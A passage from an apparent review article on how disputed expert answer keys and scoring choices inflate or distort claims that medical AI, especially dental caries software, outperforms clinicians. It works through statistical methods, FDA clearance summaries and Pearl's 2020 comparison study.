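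A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images without seeing those labels. They judged 23 of the 50 indeterminate. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8% with the system's help, and the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 25 images labeled healthy in the collection, they judged 14 indeterminate and five arthritic.

This is weaker evidence of shared errors than it might seem. The odds ratio for the system's benefit fell only from 1.23 to 1.16, so the result may have lost significance partly because there were fewer images. Baltay and colleagues acknowledge that the new panel may also have graded more severely. Before the panel's members discussed the cases, their kappa for the yes-or-no diagnosis was only 0.38, so their key isn't clearly better than the original. But the experiment shows that an AI system's apparent benefit can depend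 on who wrote the key.

An imperfect answer key can make an AI system's score too high or too low, as *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) points out. In their dermatology study, Stutz and colleagues found that ignoring uncertainty in the answer key made AI systems look better than they were.

A score above the estimated ceiling should make researchers suspicious. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which studies software that labels emotions, treats such a score as a sign that the ceiling estimate is too low, that test labels have leaked to the model, or that the score and the ceiling were calculated in ways that don't match. It doesn't allow the conclusion that the software is superhuman. The same rule seems sensible for diagnosis, where shared errors are another possible cause.

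Disagreement between clinicians limits only the accuracy that researchers can measure. An AI system trained on many clinicians' labels can average out their random mistakes and become more accurate than any of them, but this is hard to show without more accurate diagnoses to test it against.

### Certifying a machine as better than its annotators

Xu, Walder and Xu (2023), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, propose a way to show, without knowing the right answers, that a machine is more accurate than the average human annotator. They calculate an upper limit for the annotators' average accuracy and a lower limit for the machine's. The machine is more accurate if its lower limit is higher than the annotators' upper limit.

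The upper limit assumes that one annotator is at least as likely as usual to be right when another is right. Two annotators with accuracies p₁ and p₂ are then both right on at least p₁p₂ of the cases. They agree whenever both are right, so their agreement is at least p₁p₂. For K annotators, this leads to

average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement),

where the average covers all K² pairings, including each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. Because those self-pairings make the limit less strict, Xu and colleagues often leave them out. For two annotators who each have an accuracy of 90% and agree on 82% of cases, the limit without self-pairings is √0.82, or 90.6%.

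This shortcut can fail when annotators differ in skill. If one of two annotators is right 95% of the time and the other 55%, and their errors are independent, they agree on 54.5% of cases. The shortcut then puts the upper limit on their average accuracy at 73.8%, but the actual average is 75%. Including the self-pairings raises the limit to 87.9%, which is valid but much less useful.

The machine's lower limit is its measured agreement with the answer key:

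machine's real accuracy ≥ agreement with the key.

This assumes that when the answer key is wrong, the machine gives the right answer at least as often as any particular wrong one. Its right answers are then marked wrong at least as often as its wrong answers are marked right. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the machine must be right in at least half of the cases that the key gets wrong.

The machine that imitates dentists fails this condition because it is wrong about every misleading surface. The method would still rate it as superhuman, even though its real accuracy is two points lower than a typical dentist's. The dentists agree with each other on 84% of surfaces, which gives an upper limit of about 92%, and the machine agrees with the majority of a very large panel on 100%.

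Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions by having ten people identify the most common color or shape in 100 computer-generated images per task. Both assumptions held. For example, when most people misidentified the most common shape, the weaker of two models was right 58% of the time and the stronger one 90%. But the models had trained on other generated images, apparently with the correct answers, so they could not have learned people's mistakes. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether the method would work for a machine trained on clinicians' labels.

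The method also needs a large sample. Its confidence that the machine is better is at least

1 − exp(−2Ntᵤ²) − exp(−2Ntₗ²),

where N is the number of cases, and tᵤ and tₗ are the allowances for sampling error in the upper and lower limits. On a test of 10,000 sentence pairs, one language model scored 91.9%, compared with an upper limit of 87.9% for humans, and the confidence was above 99.9%. On a test of 1,821 movie-review sentences, another model's lead of about three points gave a confidence of at most 62%.

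In the bitewing study by Giannakopoulos and colleagues, the two experts agreed on 96% of surfaces. If each expert is compared only with the other and not with themselves, the upper limit on their accuracy is √0.96, or about 98%. Diagnocat's measured accuracy of 91.6% is too low to show by this method that it is more accurate than the experts.

Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions against some correct answers where possible. A dental researcher could do this with a modest number of sectioned teeth.

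### Comparing the machine with experts' disagreement

Another approach accepts that experts disagree and tests whether the machine fits in with them. Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues, in *Discrepancy Ratio*, evaluate a model against several annotators while taking into account how much the annotators differ from each other. A version based on agreement, which *Learn2Agree* (2021) uses, is

Δ = average of S(κ) between the machine and each expert / average of S(κ) between pairs of experts,

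where S(κ) = 1 / (1 + e^−κ) keeps every value positive. *Learn2Agree* interprets a ratio above 1 as meaning that the machine performs better than the average annotator.

S(κ) makes large differences in kappa look small. In the simulation by Richie and colleagues, the model's average kappa with the raters was more than twice the raters' average kappa with each other, but putting those averages into the formula gives a ratio of only 1.09.

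The more serious problem is that the ratio measures closeness to the experts, which is a good guide to accuracy only if their mistakes are mostly independent noise. In the example with misleading X-rays, dividing each machine's percent agreement with dentists by the dentists' agreement with each other gives 1.07 for the imitating machine and 0.98 for the perfect one. Daks and colleagues report that their medical imaging models exceeded the best human experts in their datasets. The models may well have been excellent, but a favorable discrepancy ratio isn't enough to show it.

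Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, developed a related pair of measures for cases where doctors can write any diagnosis. Seven resident physicians and several language models read 360 medical conversations and gave three possible diagnoses for each. Another program checked whether differently worded diagnoses meant the same thing.

With k diagnoses from each side, precision is the share of the k² possible pairs that match, and recall is the share of conversations with at least one match. These are measures of agreement between two lists, whereas precision and recall usually compare a machine with a correct answer. The relative version of either measure is

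[(1 − H) × M_best + H × M_mean] / [(1 − H) × D_worst + H × D_mean].

M_best and M_mean are the machine's highest and average agreement with the doctors, and D_worst and D_mean are the lowest and average agreement between pairs of doctors. The researchers choose a value between 0 and 1 for H, which they call hardness. At H = 1, the formula compares the two averages, much like the discrepancy ratio. At H = 0, it compares the machine's agreement with the doctor it agrees with most to the agreement between the two doctors who differ most.

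That makes H = 0 a very easy test. All eight language models passed it on the precision of their first diagnosis, including three that scored only 0.88 at H = 1. A machine could pass by resembling a single doctor, even one who was unusually bad at diagnosis.

At H = 1, the best model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 1.15 for the precision of its first diagnosis and 1.16 for recall with three diagnoses. Kopanichuk and colleagues conclude that it reliably outperforms the experts on relative recall. But a score above 1 only means that the model agreed with the residents more than they agreed with each other, which could happen because its diagnoses were less noisy. In the study, the residents' agreement scores varied more than the models', which fits this explanation.

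In half of the conversations, an expert played a patient with a scripted disease, so the researchers could have checked how often the models and the residents identified it. This would have been a better test because it wouldn't have depended on the residents' opinions, though a script may contain too little information to diagnose the disease.

### Separating clear cases from contested ones

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting results separately by how strongly the experts agreed. The paper assumes that the answer key is the majority answer, that another expert would choose it with probability p, the share of the panel that did, and that labels for different cases are independent. The expert's expected accuracy is then p, with a standard error of √[p(1 − p) / N] for N cases. If three of five experts choose the majority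 answer on every case, another expert should score about 60%.

They also calculate the expected F1 score, a common measure that combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that match the key. If a share m of cases is positive according to the key, then

expected F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p).

An expert who has a 90% chance of labelling each case correctly has an expected F1 score of 0.90 when half the cases are positive, but only 0.15 when 1% are. A low F1 score for a rare disease can therefore reflect the disease's rarity more than the expert's skill.

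Elangovan and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labeled for the key and three others had read separately. One task was to spot support devices, such as tubes. The accuracies were:

| How the five radiologists voted | Images | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 5 to 0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |

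The models looked almost as good as radiologists on the most contested images but were 26 points worse on the unanimous ones. A test of mostly contested images would have hidden this large difference in skill.

Some of the other comparisons are less convincing. For an enlarged heart, Gemini 3's F1 was two points below the radiologists' overall but 35 points below on the 162 unanimous images. Only about six of those images were positive, so a few different answers could change the 35-point gap a lot.

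A machine can also exceed the expected accuracy p. Suppose 60% of radiologists would give a certain answer and the key records it. A radiologist chosen at random has a 60% chance of matching the key, but a machine that always gives the most common answer will match it every time. Elangovan and colleagues suggest that expected accuracy in such cases is about 60% for both humans and machines, but this is true of a machine only if its answers vary in the same way as radiologists' answers.

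Five experts' votes give only a rough estimate of how contested a case is. If 80% of all radiologists would mark a finding, a panel of five will vote 3 to 2 in favor about 20% of the time. Most dental and psychiatric answer keys use fewer than five experts, so sorting their cases by agreement would be even less precise.

Cases on which all clinicians agree help identify a weak system, but they are likely to be the easiest. A system that detects obvious cavities well may not help a dentist with faint shadows in the enamel. And if five dentists all miss the same lesion, the researchers will treat the case as certain and count a system that finds the lesion as wrong.

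## How the correct answer is decided when experts differ

When several experts write an answer key, researchers need a rule for combining their opinions, and the choice of rule can change which machine looks better. In this invented example, five dentists each say which of ten teeth are decayed:

| Tooth | A | B | C | D | E | Votes for decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decay | Decay | Decay | Decay | Decay | 5 |
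| 2 | Decay | Decay | Decay | Decay | – | 4 |
| 3 | Decay | Decay | Decay | – | – | 3 |
| 4 | Decay | Decay | – | Decay | – | 3 |
| 5 | Decay | Decay | – | – | – | 2 |
| 6 | – | – | Decay | Decay | – | 2 |
| 7 | – | – | Decay | – | – | 1 |
| 8 | – | – | – | Decay | – | 1 |
| 9 | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| 10 | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |

Suppose a microscope then shows decay in teeth 1 to 5 and also in tooth 9, which none of the dentists suspected. One machine marks exactly those six teeth, while a more conservative machine marks only teeth 1 and 2.

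| Rule for the answer key | Decayed teeth in the key | Accuracy of the perfect machine | Accuracy of the cautious machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist E alone | 1 | 50% | 90% |
| At least four of five dentists | 1, 2 | 60% | 100% |
| Majority vote | 1 to 4 | 80% | 80% |
| Votes weighted by estimated reliability | 1 to 5 | 90% | 70% |
| Microscope | 1 to 5, 9 | 100% | 60% |

The cautious system scores 40 points higher than the perfect one under the two strictest rules, but 40 points lower when microscopic examination decides the correct answer.

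### One expert or a vote

An answer key written by one expert contains all of that expert's mistakes and favors machines with a similar threshold for diagnosing decay. If dentist A had written the key instead of dentist E, the perfect machine would have scored 90% instead of 50%.

A majority vote removes many of the mistakes that individual dentists make independently, but it can be more likely than a single dentist to miss lesions that most dentists miss. If three dentists had the average sensitivity (31%) and specificity (87%) from Quintus and Schulze's study and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would correctly identify 95% of the sound surfaces but only 23% of the decayed ones. A machine that found the remaining decay would appear to be giving false positives.

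Some researchers require a supermajority, which makes the key stricter still. Suppose each of four dentists has a 60% chance of marking a certain lesion. At least three of them will mark it only about 48% of the time, so the key will probably leave it out even though most dentists would see it. This can raise or lower a machine's score, because the machine isn't penalized for missing a contested lesion, but finding one counts as a false alarm.

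### Two filings from Pearl

Pearl used a supermajority of dentists to set the correct answers when it tested Second Opinion Panoramic, software that marks suspected decay, dark areas around root tips and impacted wisdom teeth on X-rays of the whole jaw. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the software in November 2025. According to the company's summary in the FDA (2025) clearance file, four dentists independently outlined findings on 795 images. The answer key included a finding only if at least three of them agreed, so a spot that only two marked as a lesion counted as healthy.

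The main score was the wAFROC, a relative of the AUC for tasks in which a reader has to mark the right place. It is roughly the probability that a real lesion gets a higher rating than the most suspicious false mark on a healthy image. Pearl tested the software alone, then compared dentists' readings with and without it:

| Finding | Software alone: wAFROC (target) | Software alone: lesions found | Dentists' gain in wAFROC | Dentists' gain in lesions found |
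|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impacted wisdom teeth | 0.98 (0.78) | 99% | 0.01 | 2 points |
| Dark areas at root tips | 0.81 (0.71) | 82% | 0.07 | 20 points |
| Decay | 0.72 (0.70) | 77% | 0.03 | 12 points |

The software only just beat its target for decay. Dentists who used it found noticeably more of the decay in the answer key, without a statistically significant increase in false alarms. Their overall gain for decay was small, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.06. These gains show that the software brought readers closer to what at least three of four dentists would mark, and some of the "false alarms" may have been real lesions that only two of the four had seen. The summary doesn't give the number of readers. It also lists image-level gains for wisdom teeth and root tips that are identical to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

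Even when everyone agrees that a lesion exists, researchers have to decide how closely the software's outline must match the one in the key. Pearl's filing for a children's version of the software, which the FDA (2025) cleared in May, includes results for an earlier Pearl device under two matching rules. Both rules set a minimum Jaccard index, which is the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. For outlines of equal size, an index of 0.4 means that they share 57% of their area, and 0.5 means 67%. Raising the minimum from 0.4 to 0.5 lowered the 95% confidence interval for the same device's caries wAFROC from 0.73–0.79 to 0.61–0.68.

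The children's version found 942 of the 1,085 lesions in its own key, or 87%. It also made 1,445 marks where the key showed no decay, so about 60% of its marks counted as false alarms. Some of these false alarms may have been real decay, but how many is hard to guess because the summary doesn't identify who wrote the key.

### Settling disagreements

Adjudication can correct oversights, since a dentist who missed a shadow may agree that it is there once a colleague points it out. It usually does not correct mistakes that all the experts made, because adjudicators look only at the disagreements. In the ten-tooth example, they would not discuss tooth 9.

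Discussion can also give one person a lot of influence. In the Munich study by Meusburger and colleagues, the group's final answers on root-tip inflammation closely matched one experienced dentist's first readings but not those of most other dentists. That dentist may have been right from the start or may just have been persuasive.

VideaHealth, another dental AI company, had several dentists label 378 X-rays for a test and one dentist adjudicate their labels, according to its summary in a clearance file that the FDA (2025) issued in September. This kept much of the labeling dentists' noise out of the answer key, but any bias in the adjudicator's judgment could affect every contested image. For a separate test of the software alone, three dentists wrote the key for 1,445 other X-rays, so the two tests used different standards.

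Twenty readers then examined the 378 X-rays with and without the software. They detected decay and dark areas at root tips significantly better with it, whether it was set to favor sensitivity or specificity. The summary doesn't give the size of either improvement. It reports an average "aided improvement" of 0.002% across eight findings. That figure appears in a passage comparing two ways of displaying the software's marks, so it is unclear whether it measures the benefit of the software or the difference between the displays.

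One way to choose between these methods is to check which gives the most repeatable answer key, although a repeatable key can still be wrong. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and Shetty, 2021) compared individual readers, majority votes and panel discussions on 1,100 chest X-rays, partly to see which was most repeatable.

### Estimating the truth and the raters' errors together

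Statistical models can estimate which raters are reliable even when the correct answers are unknown. The best known, the Dawid-Skene algorithm, dates from 1979. It typically starts with something like a majority vote and uses it to estimate how often each rater is right. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the more reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

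In a simplified version applied to the ten teeth, dentists A and B match the majority on nine teeth, while C, D and E match it on seven. Each vote is weighted by the logarithm of the dentist's odds of being right, which is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 for A and B, and ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 for the others. On tooth 5, the two votes for decay total 4.4 and the three against total 2.5, so the answer changes to decay. A and B now match the key on all ten teeth and the others match it on only six, so A and B have even more influence in the next round.

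In this example the change was correct, but it could easily have been wrong. The standard model assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, so its estimate of A's and B's skill rose because they gave identical answers on every tooth. Two dentists who had learned the same bad habit from the same teacher would also give identical answers.

Hui and Walter proposed a related method in 1980 for two tests, or two raters, used on two groups of patients. Each group's results form a two-by-two table with three independent proportions, giving six in total. There are also six unknowns: each rater's sensitivity and specificity, and how common the disease is in each group. Researchers can solve for all six unknowns as long as the disease is more common in one group and each rater is equally accurate in both groups.

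This method also depends on clinicians' errors being independent. If two dentists miss exactly the same lesions and make no other mistakes, their estimated accuracy will be perfect, and so will that of an AI system that makes the same errors.

*From inconsistent annotations to ground truth* (Klein, Büttner and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these rules against microscopic examination of the teeth. Five dentists used X-rays to classify 1,007 surfaces of extracted teeth as sound, decayed in the enamel or decayed into the dentin. Their agreement was only 0.41 (Fleiss' kappa). The researchers then sectioned the teeth and found that 63% of the surfaces were sound, 28% had enamel decay and 9% had dentin decay.

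The study compared four ways of merging the dentists' labels. Besides majority vote and Dawid-Skene, it included a weighted vote, which used 60 surfaces with known answers to measure each dentist's reliability, and MACE, a statistical model that also estimates how often each rater is just guessing. These are the median AUCs for the X-rays:

| Source of the labels | Sound surfaces | Enamel decay | Dentin decay |
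|---|---|---|---|
| Typical single dentist | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Majority vote | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Weighted vote | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| MACE | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

Majority vote was always the method furthest from the truth. MACE came closest on X-rays, where it did about as well as the best single dentist. Dawid-Skene came closest when the researchers combined the X-rays with near-infrared images of the same teeth, with AUCs of 0.79, 0.74 and 0.90.

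Surprisingly, a majority vote of five dentists did worse than a typical dentist. This is probably partly because majority voting works badly when most voters miss the lesion, and the median dentist found only 46% of the enamel lesions, with one finding just 4%. The researchers acknowledge that their resampling could over-represent individual dentists, which may also have exaggerated the gap. The 95% intervals for majority vote and MACE overlap widely. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a majority vote as the safe default, especially for early decay.

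Stutz and colleagues use the experts' opinions to generate many plausible answer keys, rather than a single one, and score the AI system against each. In a simple yes-or-no version with no initial preference for either answer, a 3-to-2 vote among dentists for decay leaves a 34% chance that most such dentists would call the tooth sound. After a 5-to-0 vote, the chance is under 2%. However, researchers have to assume how reliable the experts are. In the dermatology study, changing this assumption moved the measured performance of AI systems by several percentage points, enough to affect which one looked best.

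### Examining the tooth

Sectioning a tooth to check for decay gives an answer key that doesn't depend on how dentists interpret the X-ray. It also tends to lower everyone's measured sensitivity, because the key includes decay that may not be visible on an X-ray.

Boldt, Schuster and colleagues (2024), in *Developing the Benchmark*, built a test of this kind for commercial caries software. They mounted extracted teeth in 153 simulated bites and X-rayed each bite from seven angles, which produced 1,071 bitewings. They also drilled artificial defects into 50 sound teeth to see whether readers would mistake them for decay. After the X-rays, they cut each decayed tooth just short of the lesion and ground it down to the lesion's deepest point. An expert graded the depth of the 68 lesions twice, three months apart, and the two sets of grades had an intraclass correlation of 0.993.

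Ten hospital dentists, ten private dentists and ten students read the X-rays. Together they had a sensitivity of 56.5%, a specificity of 95.6% and an AUC of 0.76. They mistook 45% of the artificial defects for decay. Their sensitivity was much higher than the 31% in Quintus and Schulze's study, probably in part because 45 of the 68 lesions had reached the dentin, whereas most in the earlier study had not.

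The benchmark still depends partly on dentists' opinions. Boldt's team sectioned only the teeth that two dentists had judged decayed after visual inspection, probing and X-rays. If the dentists missed decay in a tooth, the answer key lists that tooth as sound. This should be rare, since they could examine each tooth from every side, but software that detected faint lesions the dentists had missed would be marked wrong. The study did not test any AI systems.

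Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Mettes and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of deep learning-based AI models for early caries lesion detection*, measured how much the key affects an AI system's score. They trained separate models on different labels for the same X-rays. Some labels came from individual dentists, and others from combining three dentists' outlines by majority vote, by discussion or by STAPLE, a statistical method that weights the dentists by how well they agree. The last set came from micro-CT, a detailed three-dimensional scan of the extracted tooth. The researchers then scored each model on 370 new images, first against micro-CT and then against the kind of label it had learned from:

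| Labels used for training | Lesions found, micro-CT key | Lesions found, same kind of key as in training |
|---|---|---|
| Dentist 3 | 26% | 40% |
| Majority vote | 21% | 33% |
| STAPLE | 23% | 36% |
| Discussion | 33% | 44% |
| Micro-CT | 29% | 29% |

Every model trained on dentists' labels scored higher against dentists' labels than against micro-CT. The model trained on Dentist 3's labels had an AUC of about 0.61 against micro-CT and 0.81 against Dentist 3's labels. The models may have learned the dentists' habits. A simpler possible explanation is that dentists label only the lesions they can see, which are easier for any model to find. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but either effect would inflate the sensitivity a company reports when it tests against dentists' labels.

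Training on micro-CT labels did not clearly help. When the models were measured against micro-CT, the differences between them were not statistically significant, and the model trained on micro-CT labels still missed 71% of the lesions. The dataset was small, so better labels might help more in a larger study. But much of this early decay may be too faint to detect on an X-ray.

### Waiting to see what happens

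Researchers can also wait and see which patients turn out to have the disease. This works badly for early tooth decay, because once a dentist fills a suspicious spot, no one can find out whether it would have got worse. A lesion that never gets worse may still have been decay, since early decay can stop.

Judging a diagnosis by what later happens to the patient works better for cancer than for dental or psychiatric conditions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard two readers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports the final results, published in 2026. The AI group had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, but this difference was not statistically significant. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, by 6.7 percentage points, and specificity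 was 98.5% in both groups.

When later cancer diagnoses decide the correct answer, the length of follow-up affects the measured sensitivity. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) used 39 months of follow-up on British mammograms and found a sensitivity of 54% for Google's system and 44% for the first human reader. A long follow-up reveals cancers that the readers missed, but it may also count some that were not yet visible or present at the time of the scan.

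### Expert panels in psychiatry

Psychiatric researchers have no tissue to examine, so they try to improve the reference diagnosis by giving experts more information. *The LEADING guideline* (Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues, 2025) describes two closely related procedures. For a best-estimate diagnosis, expert clinicians review interviews, medical records and relatives' accounts, then agree on a diagnosis. Spitzer's "longitudinal, expert, all data" procedure, or LEAD, also requires them to use information collected over time.

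A Swedish study of young psychiatric patients, *Diagnostic validity of the MINI-KID disorder classifications*, shows how LEAD works in practice. Six months after a patient's first visit, two senior clinicians read the complete medical record and independently chose DSM-IV diagnoses. They then discussed the case, and reached agreement every time.

LEAD reduces disagreement caused by missing information or a patient's changing symptoms. For example, someone who seems to have depression at the first visit may become manic four months later, which would point to bipolar disorder. But an expert still has to decide whether the behavior in the record was mania. The record also reflects what the treating clinicians thought to ask and write down, and the Swedish experts began by extracting the diagnoses those clinicians had made. An AI system that shares the treating clinicians' bias could therefore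 appear more accurate than it is.

In *Screening efficiency of the Mood and Feelings Questionnaire (MFQ)*, two experts using LEAD assessed 30 cases without seeing each other's answers and agreed very closely, with a kappa of 0.92 for depressive disorders. Because both experts relied on the same information, this is more like agreement between two clinicians who watch the same interview than between two who interview the patient separately.

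Boberg's and Lenz's teams used simpler expert consensus for their answer keys. This can also remove individual mistakes, but it leaves any bias the experts share. Around 1970, a New York panel might have unanimously diagnosed schizophrenia where a London panel would have diagnosed mania, and a longer record would not necessarily have resolved the disagreement.

Researchers also use the LEAD label for very different amounts of work. In *Using data linkage to electronic patient records*, one psychiatrist extracted the information from English hospital records. Eijsbroek's team drew up 20 standards for reporting these methods, checked 30 published studies against them, and found that the average study left out a third of what the standards call for.

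A LEAD key can make a machine look worse if the experts had months of records and the machine had one conversation, or better if both used the same evidence. In *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, Wiebel, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2026) developed a model that uses people's written answers about their mental health to estimate how much support they need. Its estimates for 212 people correlated at 0.82 with the average ratings of two or three psychotherapists. The therapists had an interview, questionnaires and a clinical history, but they had also read the participants' written answers. That probably raised the correlation, although it makes sense for a therapist to consider what a patient has written.

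### Accuracy or agreement

Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021), who worked at Google Health, argue in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* that researchers often shouldn't call these results accuracy. They define a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. It can be a widely accepted gold standard or, if there isn't one, a substitute that correlates highly with the clinical outcome. If neither exists, they recommend dropping the terms accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, and reporting agreement with the comparison method instead. Under this rule, Diagnocat's 73% sensitivity would be reported as the share of surfaces judged decayed by two academics that Diagnocat also marked.

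It is hard to decide what counts as the best available method. A psychiatrist could reasonably say that LEAD is the best for diagnosing depression, and a dental company could say the same about a panel of dentists, since nobody can section a living patient's teeth. The requirement that a substitute correlate highly with the clinical outcome is more useful, because meeting it takes evidence that the panel's opinion predicts more than another panel's opinion.

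When results are reported as agreement, readers also naturally ask who the software agreed with and how often those people agreed with each other. None of the three device summaries reports how often the dentists who wrote the answer key disagreed, so readers can't estimate how much of each score is due to the software rather than the key.

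## Dental AI systems compared with dentists

In September 2020 Pearl announced that its AI was more accurate and more consistent than dentists at finding tooth decay. The press release, *Landmark Study Pits AI Against Human For Dental Diagnosis* (2020), described a study that the company had run on its own software. Pearl has since tested newer products for the FDA, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. But later comparisons share some of its flaws, and Pearl published enough figures to show how large those flaws can be.

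### How often Pearl's dentists agreed

The full study, *Human vs. Computer*, ran as sponsored content on the trade site Group Dentistry Now. Three dentists drew boxes around suspected decay on more than 10,000 X-rays, none of which Pearl had used to train its AI. The press release covers 8,767 X-rays. All three dentists saw no decay in 79% of them, and all three saw decay in 370 (4.2%).

At least one dentist marked decay on about 21% of the X-rays, and all three did so on only a fifth of those, or 4.2% of the total. The one-fifth figure is a better measure of their disagreement than the 4.2%, because most of the X-rays probably showed no decay. If decay were visible in 5% of them, three perfect dentists would agree that it was present in only 5%.

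The article also reports how often each pair agreed, which is enough to calculate Scott's pi:

| Dentists | Both saw decay | Neither did | Only one did | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 7.2% | 79.6% | 13.2% | 0.45 |
| 2 and 3 | 4.3% | 89.5% | 6.2% | 0.55 |
| 1 and 3 | 5.2% | 79.5% | 15.3% | 0.32 |

For example, dentists 1 and 2 agreed on 86.8% of the X-rays. Both saw decay in 7.2%, and only one did in 13.2%, so on average each saw decay in 13.8% (7.2% plus half of 13.2%). Chance agreement is therefore 0.138² + 0.862², or 0.762, and pi is (0.868 − 0.762) / (1 − 0.762), or 0.45.

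According to the press release, when two dentists saw decay, the third disagreed in nearly one in five cases. The pairwise figures suggest the rate was closer to half. Exactly two dentists saw decay in about 4.1% of the X-rays, and all three did in 4.2%.

### One point against a whole curve

Pearl treated each dentist in turn as the truth, then scored the other two dentists and the AI by AUC:

| Dentist treated as the truth | Dentist 1 | Dentist 2 | Dentist 3 | AI |
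|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist 1 | – | 0.684 | 0.627 | 0.810 |
| Dentist 2 | 0.846 | – | 0.734 | 0.850 |
| Dentist 3 | 0.862 | 0.844 | – | 0.880 |

The AI scored highest in every row, and also when Pearl used two dentists' shared answers as the truth. But with dentist 2's answers as the truth, the AI scored 0.850, only slightly above the 0.846 of dentist 1, who marked the most decay.

These scores aren't comparable, because the AI gave each X-ray a confidence score and the dentists only said yes or no. Pearl could trace a curve of sensitivity against false alarms for the AI by raising or lowering the confidence needed for a yes, but a dentist's answers give only one point. Joining that point to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the graph with straight lines gives an area of (sensitivity + specificity) / 2. This is generally smaller than the area under the curve the dentist would have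 had by giving confidence scores too.

The size of the penalty depends on the shape of the ROC curve. Suppose a reader's suspicion follows one bell curve for X-rays of decayed teeth and another of the same width for X-rays of sound teeth, and the reader's full AUC is 0.85. At the best cutoff for calling a tooth decayed, this reader has a sensitivity and specificity of about 77% each, which gives a single-point score of 0.77. A stricter reader with the same skill, who correctly clears 95% of the sound teeth, finds 43% of the decayed ones and scores 0.69.

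The dentists' published scores fit the single-point formula. When dentist 3's judgments were treated as correct, dentist 1 found roughly 88% of the decayed X-rays and cleared 84% of the others, for a score of 0.86. With the roles reversed, dentist 3 found about 26% and cleared 99%, for a score of 0.63. Both comparisons involved the same disagreements about the same X-rays. Dentist 1 scored higher under the formula because decay was rare, so finding one more decayed X-ray raised the score as much as avoiding about 16 false alarms.

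The same bell-curve assumption gives a rough estimate of how the dentists would have scored with full curves. Dentist 1's AUC against dentist 2 would rise from 0.846 to about 0.93, well above the AI's 0.850, and all six dentist scores in the table would exceed the AI's. The AI's lead could therefore easily be a product of the scoring, although this doesn't prove that the dentists were better, since their real curves might have a different shape. Pearl could have avoided the problem by setting the AI to each dentist's specificity and comparing sensitivities.

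### Nobody checked the teeth

Nobody checked the marks against the teeth, so even with fair scoring, the study could only have shown that the AI was better than one dentist at predicting another dentist's opinion.

Pearl said that it had trained its AI on millions of X-rays evaluated by hundreds of dentists. A system trained this way can agree with dentists more than they agree with each other, even if it doesn't find more real decay. But Pearl attributed the higher agreement to the AI's greater sensitivity to potential decay.

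According to a promotional note below the Group Dentistry Now article, Pearl's technology is three times as accurate as the average dentist. The study can't support this, because its lowest AUC for a dentist was 0.627 and the maximum possible AUC is 1.

### A fairer way to average readers

Studies with more readers often average the readers' sensitivities and specificities, which also puts people at a disadvantage. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, cite a review that found such averaging in at least 70% of publications comparing AI with people.

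Averaging dentists' results can understate their skill, because readers with similar skill but different levels of caution tend to lie along a curve, and the average of points on that curve falls below it. Take two dentists on the 0.85 curve from the earlier example. One clears 95% of sound X-rays and finds 43% of decayed ones, and the other clears 43% and finds 95%. They average 69% on each measure. A dentist on the same curve who cleared 69% of the sound X-rays would find about 83% of the decayed ones. An AI with the same curve would therefore seem to beat the average dentist by 14 percentage points.

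Oakden-Rayner and Palmer recommend a summary ROC curve, a standard tool for combining studies of a diagnostic test. They treat each reader as a separate study and fit a curve to all the readers' points. This requires only four counts per reader: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. The area under the fitted curve can then be compared with the AI's AUC, using a confidence interval that accounts for the small number of readers.

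Using a summary curve for the clinicians changed the comparison in some well-known studies. In a skin cancer study with 22 dermatologists, their average point fell below the AI's curve, which made the AI look better, but their summary curve had an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the AI. A pneumonia study reported that its AI was significantly better than four radiologists. The AI's AUC was 0.77, but the radiologists' summary AUC was 0.73 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.83, so the evidence for a difference was weak.

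These reanalyses are approximate because Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read most of the data off published graphs by eye. Drawing a summary curve also requires guessing how readers would perform at levels of caution that none of them used. Pearl's study had only two dentists to compare against each answer key, too few for a reliable curve.

Researchers can instead ask readers to rate their confidence, as Quintus and Schulze did with their five-point scale, and draw a curve for each reader. In an article that shares the paper's title, Oakden-Rayner objects that doctors rarely score their confidence in practice, and that an artificial task can change how they perform. Both methods correct the comparison between readers and machine, but neither can correct errors in the reference diagnoses used to score them.

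### Reporting the dentists' agreement beside the machine's

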